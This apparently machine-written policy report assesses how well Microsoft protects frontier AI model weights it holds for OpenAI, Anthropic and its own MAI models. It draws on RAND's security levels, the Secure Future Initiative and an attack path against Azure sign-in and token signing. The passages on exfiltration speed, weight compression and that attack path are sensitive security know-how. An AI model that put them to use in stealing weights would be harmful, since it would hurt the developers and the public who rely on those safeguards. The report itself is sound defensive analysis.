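# Microsoft as Custodian of Frontier AI Model Weights: What Its Security Record Implies

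## What are model weights, and what would it take to keep them from a state?

Microsoft keeps copies of some of the world's most capable AI models on its own machines. It serves OpenAI's models to customers, trains its own models and rents computing capacity to other developers. That makes it a custodian of model weights, a party whose systems and staff physically hold a copy, whoever owns the model. It is also a hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud data centres on a global scale; the other main ones are Amazon and Google. Chinese and Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft in 2023 and 2024, and the company has since run a large security reform, the Secure Future Initiative. Whether such a company can keep frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available) from a state depends first on what there is to steal and how hard a determined state is to stop.

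### What a thief gets

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of simple arithmetic operations and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into words. The weights sit in ordinary computer files, and a thief with enough hardware can run a stolen copy as well as the owner can run the original.

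Training a model costs far more than copying and running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND that underlies most current discussion of the subject, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. These prices are old, but the gap between training and running costs is what matters here. A thief with the weights would also need the architecture, meaning the layout of the network, but this is much less closely guarded because many more employees know it, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

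A thief also avoids the controls that a company places on a model it offers over the internet. The company can turn customers away, log their requests, filter questions and answers, and close accounts, but all of these controls run on its own servers. Other safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, are part of the weights. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could remove them and spread an unrestricted version.

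A developer can cut off unauthorized access to a model it hosts, as an incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. After receiving a tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody had taken the model's weights. If someone had, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using their copy. A developer also loses control of weights it chooses to publish, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight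 Models*.

One reason a state would want model weights is to save money and time. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of drawing billions of tokens out of American models to train their own, a technique called distillation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adds that the Chinese government was probably aware and that distillation makes development markedly faster and cheaper. Stealing the weights would give a state the model itself, whereas distillation yields only an imitation.

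A state may also want model weights for their military and intelligence value. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. An intelligence service that sees a rival's model this way has an obvious interest in having a copy, if only to learn what it can do.

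None of this proves that a state has tried to steal weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though it listed other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is less reassuring than it seems, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

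### RAND's scale

For the study, Sella Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the skill and resources behind them. For each category, they described a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop those attacks. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

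| Level | Attackers it should stop | One control that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication for accounts |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software designed to make copying hard |
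| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The same country can fall under either OC4 or OC5. In RAND's scheme, OC4 covers operations that a leading cyber power can carry out more than 100 times a year, and OC5 covers the handful to which such a power gives top priority. "Safe from China" could therefore mean two quite different things, depending on how badly China wants the weights. RAND also uses more cautious wording for the highest security level. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

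RAND identified 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights and sorted them into nine groups. They range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, tampering with equipment and armed break-ins, and a strong defense against one does not make up for a weak defense against another. Eight are probably feasible only for attackers at OC4 or above, so a company can defend itself well against criminals without ever having considered those eight.

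Two of the routes directly concern custodians: extra copies of the data in less secure places, and vendors that have access to it. Even if a developer guards its own copy well, a thief can target the copy held by a less secure cloud host. RAND does give cloud providers some credit, but at SL1, the bottom of its scale. It lists their data centres among that level's physical protections and notes that an organisation gains a variety of protections simply by using a modern cloud.

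In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." Companies would first have to develop several of the necessary measures, probably with help from the national security community, and some of the work could take years. RAND also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not feasibly defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

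The scale is based on structured expert opinion, and the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would already be enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND describes its lists of controls as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It seems reasonable to treat a rating of SL2 or SL3 as fairly informative, and to expect a good deal of separate proof for a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5.

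### Where the leading developers stand

Most of the work since 2024 has gone into SL5, the top of the scale. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Its co-lead, Lisa Thiergart (2025), put its size at about 40 people in *Security*, and said in a talk that year that it aimed to give US laboratories the option of deploying SL5 within three years. A first version of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), turned RAND's sketch into requirements for AI data centres. The June 2026 edition on the task force's site has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, because companies have to plan those years ahead. The target date is now 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national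 effort to reach SL5.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five-step approach RAND used for weights to the know-how behind a model, and identifies 44 attack routes. Weights are stored in specific places, but know-how is harder to protect because an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation.

The most recent evidence of actual security comes from a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026, on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

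Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact placement, but it weakens the broader conclusion less, because Anthropic had conceded much the same thing in August. Faisal recounts that in a risk report that month, the company placed sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who use new chains of zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about), outside the scope of its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer had good enough security against them. An earlier Anthropic policy had a similar scope. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it as covering criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, non-targeted techniques. A separate commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates frontier companies at roughly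 SL3.

These accounts differ by perhaps half a level, and all of them place the two developers below SL4, the first level meant to protect against state attackers. The reported ratings cover only the developers, not the cloud companies that run their models.

### Size, speed and limits on outgoing data

The size of model weights helps the defender. Unlike a password, a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and moving that much data takes time.

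A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days. A thief with the faster connection could finish in one night, before anybody has looked into an alarm, while the slower connection gives a security team more than a week to notice something odd and cut it off.

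This is the reasoning behind SL4's hardware limits on output. Such a limit can interfere little with normal use, because text is tiny compared with weights. At about six bytes per English word, 10 megabits per second carries some 200,000 words every second, more than enough for a small deployment. The experts in RAND's study still argued heatedly over whether output limits are extremely useful and barely hinder legitimate work, or are ineffective and harmful to that work.

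Scale explains part of the disagreement. A service with hundreds of millions of users sends out far more text than one small cluster, and sends it from many places. If an intruder can use 100 exits at once, each limited to 10 megabits per second, the total is 1 gigabit per second and copying again takes 2.2 hours. A limit therefore has to apply to the total outgoing traffic.

Legitimate copying adds another difficulty, because a company moves terabytes when it sends a new model to its data centres. The SL5 Task Force's solution is to confine each protected store of weights to one facility and physically cap the data that can cross its boundary. Any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The cap is supposed to hold even if every other defence fails.

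Lower precision works in the thief's favour. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits, accepting a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a model that needs less memory and runs faster. Every halving of the bits also halves the copying time:

| Storage per weight | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
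| One byte | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Half a byte | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |

A thief can compress model weights further than a developer would, because a stolen file does not have to run efficiently while it is in transit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports compression of well over 16 times with minimal trade-offs. A defender who bases a limit on outbound data on the file's size on disk will overestimate how long that limit would delay a theft.

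Researchers have also looked for ways to detect weights that an intruder disguises as normal traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking what a model server sends out, to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

### Weights in storage and weights in use

The usual way to protect a stored file is to encrypt it, keep the key in a separate system and give very few people access to either. Someone who steals the file without the key has a terabyte of data they can't read.

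A model is harder to protect while it is answering questions. Ordinary hardware cannot compute with encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the server obtains the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into memory. A large model usually needs a group of several chips, and the operator runs as many of these groups as demand requires, across multiple data centres. Each group holds the whole model unencrypted. Each also needs administrators, software updates, monitoring tools and some connection to the outside world to serve customers.

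RAND's SL5 benchmark requires stored weights to be completely isolated from outside networks but makes an exception for production use. It calls for more research before a company could meet SL5 while serving a model to customers. A developer could, at some cost, keep an unreleased model in an isolated facility, but it cannot do so with a model that a hyperscaler sells to the public continuously.

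A company can still limit access to the weights by giving most people and programs an interface that returns only the model's answers, which is all they need. It can also authorise fewer people to access the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a limit in the low tens, but others called this unnecessary, unjustified or infeasible, and it is hard to see how so small a group could run a service spread over many data centres. The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in use so that the machine's operator cannot read it. They saw it as the strategic next step, although in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production.

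## Which frontier models does Microsoft hold, and in what role?

Microsoft serves AI models continuously to customers around the world, a case that RAND's SL5 benchmark left for further research. Its role varies by model. It runs OpenAI's models under a licence, trains a family of its own, and rents hardware to Anthropic, which operates Claude on it. All of these models are available in Microsoft Foundry, the part of the Azure cloud where companies choose and use AI models, so a customer may hardly notice who runs each one. Whose staff could copy a model's weights depends on who runs it.

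### OpenAI's models under licence

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and held roughly 27 percent of its for-profit company after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), and OpenAI had to keep its API, the interface that other companies' programs use, exclusively on Azure. Both arrangements were to last until OpenAI declared artificial general intelligence (AGI) and an independent panel of experts verified the declaration.

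Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and extend to models that come after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails." Its rights to research IP, which the companies define as the confidential methods behind the development of models and systems, were to end once the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Research IP does not include model weights, model architecture, the code that runs a model, the code for fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular use) or IP related to data centre hardware and software, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these.

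As an exception, models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research count as research IP. Microsoft's rights to these models were due to lapse at least two years sooner than its rights to commercial models, even though the weights are the same kind of file and an internal model may well be more capable than a commercial one.

Microsoft retains nearly everything needed to run a commercial OpenAI model, including the architecture and software that a thief with only the weights would lack. If the same accounts have access to all of it, a single break-in could give an attacker a working model.

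Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement on April 27, 2026, and both published the same list of changes (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now serve all its products from any cloud, although Azure still gets them first unless Microsoft cannot provide what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap and regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

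Neither company mentioned research IP in April, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft still has the rights to internal models that it had in October, or when those rights would expire.

The loss of exclusivity doesn't remove any weights from Microsoft's machines, but it allows more companies to hold them. OpenAI had already started making deals with other cloud providers. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reports that OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to use Google's cloud to run its services. In February 2026 Amazon became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. A thief may now have several hosts to target for an OpenAI model, and better security at Microsoft would not protect a copy at Google or Amazon.

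### Does Microsoft have the files?

Microsoft could in principle have its licence to use OpenAI's weights without possessing them, if OpenAI's staff kept the files and ran the service.

The current flagship shows why this is unlikely. Microsoft (2026) made GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's reasoning model for the most demanding work, generally available in Foundry on November 17, 2026, along with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers can use Astra through 28 Azure regions, each a cluster of data centres in one part of the world. They can also require that their data be processed within the United States, the European Union or the Asia-Pacific region. A model can process data only where its weights are, so each of those three zones must hold at least one full copy of Astra. Given the volume of requests, the total number of copies is surely much higher than three. It need not be 28 or a multiple of 28,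 because the cheapest option lets Microsoft send a request to whichever region has room.

Microsoft probably holds the weights of OpenAI's commercial models and runs them itself. It sells access to the models on its own price list, reserves dedicated capacity for customers who pay for it, and has the rights to the weights and the code that runs them. Microsoft also tells customers when another company operates a model in Foundry, as Anthropic does with Claude. Even if OpenAI engineers ran part of the service, the weights would still be on Microsoft's hardware.

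Customers can reach only the interface. The two companies did not say in either announcement how many Microsoft employees can reach the files. The group may include more than the engineers who keep the service running. Under the October terms, Microsoft may pursue AGI by itself, but if it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone has declared AGI, the resulting models must stay below a limit on computing power. That limit makes sense only if Microsoft's researchers are allowed to work with OpenAI's IP.

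Unreleased models are harder to trace, and they matter more, because a state that steals one gets something it cannot rent. Some are commercial models awaiting launch. Microsoft already had results from its own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on the day the model went on sale in Foundry. The model must have been running there beforehand, and Microsoft needed time to distribute it to three parts of the world. Microsoft probably has OpenAI's models before launch routinely, since OpenAI's products normally ship first on Azure. It could have them for days or months beforehand.

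Some unreleased OpenAI models are probably on Azure, but it is not known whether the strongest are. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* names the Azure Kubernetes Service, which distributes computing jobs among large groups of machines, as something OpenAI depends on to train its models and may struggle to replace. If so, the weights of those models are on Azure from the first day of training, as are the intermediate copies that developers save in case a run fails. This is a passing remark in the trade press, and it doesn't specify which models OpenAI trains there. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement to buy another $250 billion of Azure services is consistent with it. But Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing needs in the same agreement, so OpenAI is free to train its strongest models elsewhere.

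### The MAI models

Microsoft's AI division, Microsoft AI, owns its MAI models outright. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* introduced seven of them in June 2026. The flagship was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model. According to The Stack, Microsoft trained it from scratch without distilling any other company's model.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that the model has about one trillion weights, of which 35 billion are active at a time. The model is a mixture of experts, which means each token passes through only a small part of the network, here about 3.5 percent, so the model needs less computation to run. A thief would still need all the weights, because different tokens use different parts. At one byte per weight, the whole model is about one terabyte, the same size as the example above.

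Microsoft's own tests place its MAI models closer to the frontier than independent benchmarks do. Microsoft AI calls MAI-Thinking-1 a medium-sized model and rates it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* cites independent benchmarks that put MAI well behind OpenAI and Anthropic, at about the level of DeepSeek V3.2. The article also faults Microsoft for comparing its models only with smaller or vaguely specified rivals. A state would gain little from stealing a model at that level, since anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek V3.2.

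That assessment predates the seven models Microsoft released on November 17, 2026. In Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), the company again chose its own opponents:

| Model | Microsoft's comparison | Relative price or cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | 98% of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% |
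| MAI Code 2 Flash | Matches GPT-6 Luna | 65% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Beats GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E benchmark | Under 2% per task |

The coding figures suggest a developer that is close behind the leaders and competes mainly on price. GPT-6.1 Sol was no longer OpenAI's latest Sol model when Microsoft made the comparison, because GPT-6.2 Sol went on sale in Foundry the same day.

MAI Cyber 2 Flash deserves more concern. It finds vulnerabilities in code, confirms that they are real and repairs them, and the first two skills are as useful to an attacker as to a defender. A state with no interest in Microsoft's general-purpose models might still want this one for its cyber abilities, which are what China's spy chief singled out in American models. Microsoft plans to offer it only inside a security tool with the working title Codename MDASH (Microsoft, *From model choice to your durable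 advantage*, 2026), so customers should not have access to the weights.

Microsoft serves the other MAI models through several of its products. MAI Code 2 is available in GitHub, the company's platform for software developers, and the newest image models are in public preview in Foundry. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) announced that developers would also be able to use its models outside Azure, through OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten, and to "tune the weights directly" for the first time. OpenRouter mainly passes requests on to other companies, but Fireworks and Baseten run models for their customers, and a company needs a copy of the weights to tune them. Firms much smaller than Microsoft therefore probably hold at least some MAI weights. systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*, a wiki article and thus a weak source, lists most MAI models as unavailable for public download.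 Its main exception is MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft derived from a DeepSeek model and which needs no protection from theft.

Where Microsoft trains the MAI models is uncertain. Its own data centres are the obvious candidate, but it also has access to other companies' machines. Microsoft has optimised MAI-Thinking-1 for the Maia 200, a chip it designed, but that optimisation is for running the finished model and doesn't show where the model was trained.

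### Licensed weights

Since November 2026 Microsoft has also offered to license MAI weights to its customers, under the name MAI Licensed Weights. *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that companies may run them only in Azure. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) describes how a customer adapts a frontier MAI model and runs it in its own part of Azure, while Microsoft keeps the weights unpublished. Its example is the telephone company AT&T, which it says achieved a fiftyfold reduction in cost.

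A customer adapts a model by training it further on its own data, which changes the weights somewhat and produces a new file. The adapted model keeps most of the original's abilities, so someone who steals AT&T's version gets something close to Microsoft's model, and every new licensee adds another copy worth stealing.

These copies are in the customers' tenants, which are organisations' separate areas within the shared cloud. A customer normally decides who has an account in its tenant and what each account can do, so a careless customer could expose a model that Microsoft guards well elsewhere. The risk depends largely on whether the customer's administrators can open the weight files or can only start the model and send it requests. "Licensed weights" could describe either arrangement. Hardware isolation could in principle prevent even the customer from opening the files.

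The Azure-only condition gives Microsoft some control, since it can see which tenants have a copy and shut one down. It also means a flaw in Azure itself could expose all the licensed copies at once.

A related service called Frontier Tuning trains a MAI model on records of how a company's staff do their work. Microsoft AI tells customers that their "institutional knowledge becomes part of the model." A thief who copied such a model might recover some of the customer's knowledge along with the model's general abilities.

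### Claude on Azure

Microsoft offered Anthropic's models in Foundry before their weights ran on Azure. In November 2025, Microsoft, Anthropic and the chip maker NVIDIA announced a partnership in which Anthropic committed to buy Azure capacity. But as late as April 25, 2026, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum explained that Claude in Foundry used infrastructure managed by Anthropic (Microsoft Q&A, 2026). Even for customers who selected a region in Sweden or Germany, processing did not take place entirely inside Azure's data centres. Microsoft could therefore offer Claude through this service without holding its weights.

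That changed later in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* now gives customers two hosting options. One runs some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Azure infrastructure, and the other runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic operates the service in both cases. Verdict reports that the second option remains for models and features not yet available on Azure, and the companies intend to offer the same models and features on both. If they do, more Claude models will run on Microsoft's machines.

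Microsoft confirms that, under the first option, Azure processes the requests and Anthropic operates the inference (running the model to answer them). The machines are NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra systems, which need the weights in memory to produce an answer, so the weights of some Claude models are on Azure hardware whenever the service is running. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* adds that Anthropic is the "data processor," a legal role that concerns customers' data and does not affect who can read the weights.

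Microsoft is a custodian of both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude, but an intruder would face different obstacles to stealing each model's weights. Microsoft's engineers have to handle OpenAI's weights to run the service, so an intruder who took over the right engineer's account might get close to the files. Nobody at Microsoft should ordinarily need to touch Claude's weights. To reach those, an intruder would have to steal Anthropic's credentials or attack the layer underneath, meaning the hardware and the software that divides Azure's machines among tenants. Microsoft runs that layer, and how well it separates Microsoft's staff from Anthropic's files depends on its technical design, not on the agreement about who operates the service.

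Anthropic may also use Azure for more than the Foundry service. A company can use the computing capacity it buys for training or internal research, which in this case would put the weights of unreleased models on Azure as well. It is unclear whether Anthropic does this.

### Other developers and rented machines

Foundry offers more than 11,000 models. Many have public weights, so where they run doesn't affect their secrecy. The relevant models here are closed ones from other leading developers. In November 2026 Microsoft announced that Meta's Muse Wonder, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Ember would arrive soon, and Foundry's automatic model selector already chooses among 44 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. But a listing in Foundry is poor evidence that Microsoft holds a model's weights. Foundry offered Claude for months while its weights were elsewhere, and the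 same could be true of Meta's models when they arrive.

Microsoft rents some of its computing capacity from smaller cloud firms, including CoreWeave and Nebius, because demand has grown faster than it can build data centres. When Microsoft puts a model on rented machines, the firm that owns them becomes another custodian, with its own guards, technicians and maintenance accounts. Microsoft can improve its own security without improving that firm's. The published terms between Microsoft and OpenAI contain no rule about placing weights with a third company. Which models run on rented machines, if any, is probably the largest unknown about Microsoft's custody.

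In the table below, certainty refers to whether Microsoft's own hardware holds a copy of the weights.

| Models | Owner | Host and operator | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Azure, almost certainly with Microsoft as operator; OpenAI may also use other clouds | Very high |
| OpenAI models awaiting release | OpenAI | Azure for some time before launch | High, but the length of time is unknown |
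| OpenAI models in training or for internal use | OpenAI | Azure for some, other clouds possible | Moderate; no particular model confirmed |
| MAI models | Microsoft | Azure; probably Fireworks and Baseten for some | Very high for finished models; training site unconfirmed |
| MAI models under Licensed Weights | Microsoft, with adaptations by customers | Customers' tenants in Azure | High, but who can open the files is unclear |
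| Some Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Anthropic | Azure, with Anthropic as operator | Very high |
| Other Claude models in Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Low; this service does not require a copy on Azure |
| Muse Wonder and other forthcoming Meta models | Meta | Unknown | Unknown |

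## Does the Secure Future Initiative cover AI models and their weights?

The Secure Future Initiative covers the weights on Microsoft's machines because it covers nearly everything Microsoft runs. But in its published summaries, Microsoft does not name weights as something to protect or describe any controls designed for them. Weights stored on Azure probably benefit a good deal from the initiative's defences against stolen passwords and neglected old systems. There is no public sign that the initiative also limits how much data can leave that storage or requires a second person to approve access to it.

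### What the initiative is

Microsoft launched the initiative in November 2023 to change how it designs, builds, tests and operates its products and services. *Security above all else* (2024) announced an expansion in May 2024, after the Chinese and Russian breaches. By November 2025, Microsoft had the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers working on security, according to its *Securing our future* (2025).

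The work has six parts, which Microsoft calls pillars: identities and secrets, tenants and production systems, networks, engineering systems, threat detection, and response. The pillars had 28 objectives in total as of Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). As of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. If there are still 28, the other ten are further behind. The July summary does not identify the three that are finished.

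### Where AI appears in it

In the July 2026 summary, Microsoft discusses AI mainly as a tool that attackers use to find and exploit weaknesses and defenders use to find and repair them. The clearest mention of AI as something to protect is a line saying that Azure's hardware security module, a chip that guards encryption keys, is meant to strengthen trust "for cloud and AI workloads." An AI workload is any AI job on Azure, from a customer's small chatbot to GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither the summary nor the accompanying blog post, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), mentions weights or OpenAI.

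Microsoft's longer online account of the November 2025 report goes through the objectives one by one. Its AI entries concern agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves), hidden instructions that hijack an AI system, threat modelling, and the handling of incidents in AI systems. The customer guidance in Microsoft's *Explore actionable patterns and practices from the Secure Future Initiative (SFI)* has the same emphasis. Most of this is about what an AI system might do, or be tricked into doing, rather than how to keep an intruder from copying the model.

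Two other statements come closer. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that a dedicated organisation was leading security and safety reviews of AI development, and that it was applying secure operations practices "across our AI systems." In a post about Azure's hardware, Microsoft credits the initiative with reshaping how it designs, deploys and operates its "physical cloud and AI infrastructure." The machines that hold weights are certainly AI infrastructure, and this is the closest Microsoft comes to naming them.

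Microsoft's guidance for businesses that run AI on its cloud lists model theft among the risks of training and fine-tuning, and recommends confidential computing and isolated environments for training. The guidance is more specific about model theft than Microsoft's public statements about its own security reform.

The initiative covers weights indirectly, because any rule that applies to every Microsoft account or production server also applies to those that handle weights. To cover weights by name, Microsoft would have to list them as a type of asset with their own controls, a responsible person and some measure of progress. Such controls may exist, since the full progress reports contain more detail than the summaries and a company can have good reasons to keep some protections secret. Microsoft also has a separate policy for its most capable models, the Frontier Governance Framework.

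The protection that model weights inherit from a company-wide programme can be quite strong. Attackers seeking weights often start with the same stolen accounts and unpatched software as other thieves, and a company-wide programme can address those on a scale that a small team guarding a few models could not. The drawback is that Microsoft has not publicly instructed engineers with many exceptions to close to start with those nearest a frontier model.

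### Do OpenAI's clusters fall inside it?

Microsoft defines the initiative's scope broadly. On the initiative's main page, Microsoft writes that it involves "every part of Microsoft" and is meant to protect all the company's tenants and production environments. Salim Chawro, who leads the initiative, has a remit covering all of Microsoft's infrastructure, products and services, according to Microsoft's *Salim Chawro posts*. Neither description mentions OpenAI, so whether the initiative covers AI models and their weights depends on how one applies the general wording.

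The OpenAI models that Microsoft serves through Foundry almost certainly run in a Microsoft production environment, so the initiative fully covers them. Coverage is less clear for a cluster on which OpenAI trains its own models. Microsoft owns the buildings, the network and the software that divides the machines among customers, so the initiative should cover those, but OpenAI is presumably responsible for the accounts and programs inside its part of the cluster. Microsoft's strong sign-in security for its own staff does not protect the account of an OpenAI researcher with a weak password, although Microsoft does require multifactor authentication for all Azure users.

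The same division applies to Claude, which Anthropic operates on Azure, and to the MAI weights that Microsoft licenses to customers. In both cases, the Secure Future Initiative protects the lower layers, and much of the remaining security depends on the customer's practices.

Machines that Microsoft rents from firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius fit the wording least well, because "Microsoft infrastructure" doesn't clearly include another company's data centre. In November 2025 Microsoft added a deputy security chief for its supply chain and third parties, a job that would naturally cover rented machines.

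A management change at Microsoft makes it somewhat more likely that the programme covers the clusters Microsoft runs for OpenAI. TelecomLive's *Microsoft transfers a top cybersecurity exec*, which relays a Business Insider report, says that the company's chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy, moved to the Cloud + AI group under Scott Guthrie. That group manages Azure and includes the teams that help OpenAI and other AI companies develop and run their models. Tsyganskiy and those teams now have the same boss, which should make it easier to apply Microsoft's security rules to OpenAI's clusters, but he also reports to the executive whose business those rules may slow down.

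### Who would answer for a theft?

Microsoft AI, the division that trains the MAI models, does not appear to have its own deputy security chief. Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Now Works Closely with Top AI Hires from Google* lists Umesh Shankar, corporate vice president for data, privacy and security, among the people who report to the division's head, Mustafa Suleyman, but does not give Shankar the deputy title.

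Yonatan Zunger is Microsoft's deputy security chief for AI, a role that covers the whole company. In a 2025 interview with Microsoft, he described his job as working out how things involving AI can go wrong, planning for each possibility and preparing the response to incidents. His team also tests every piece of generative AI software before Microsoft releases it. Stolen weights would count as one of the things that can go wrong, but his examples mostly concern products.

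In the same interview, Mark Russinovich, the deputy for Azure, said he was responsible for security risks in the cloud platform and the engineering systems the company depends on. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense* reports that a later reorganisation made Geoff Belknap responsible for Microsoft's core infrastructure. Responsibility for a copy of MAI-Thinking-1 on an Azure server could plausibly fall to Shankar, Zunger, Russinovich or Belknap.

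Shared responsibility is normal in a company of this size, and Microsoft's Cybersecurity Governance Council can settle who is responsible for what. The council sets the initiative's priorities and reviews the results, according to SecurityWeek. By April 2025 all 14 deputies had listed and ranked the risks in their areas, and the company now has a central risk register, which may well include theft of weights. But in the interview Zunger called artificial boundaries between teams "a factory of nasty incidents" and warned that problems can be missed when each team thinks the other owns them.

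### Getting in: identities and tenants

To judge the value of inherited protection, suppose a state hacking group wants to steal a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra from Azure.

The hackers might first try to pose as an engineer who works on the service. The identities pillar makes this hard, because phishing-resistant multifactor authentication now protects 99.97 percent of user and device pairs at Microsoft. With this kind of sign-in, a passkey or security key responds only to the genuine site, so an engineer who lands on a convincing fake page gives the hackers nothing they can reuse.

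The group could also try to forge a token, a digital pass that a computer accepts as proof of identity. To do that, it would need a signing key, the secret that makes tokens valid. Microsoft has moved the keys for its main identity systems into protected hardware and replaces them automatically. By November 2025 it had also moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign tokens for Entra ID, its identity service for organisations, to confidential computing. Microsoft made these changes in response to methods it suspects Chinese hackers used in 2023. They probably matter more to the security of stored weights than the sign-in figure does, because an attacker with a forged token can bypass even a perfect login.

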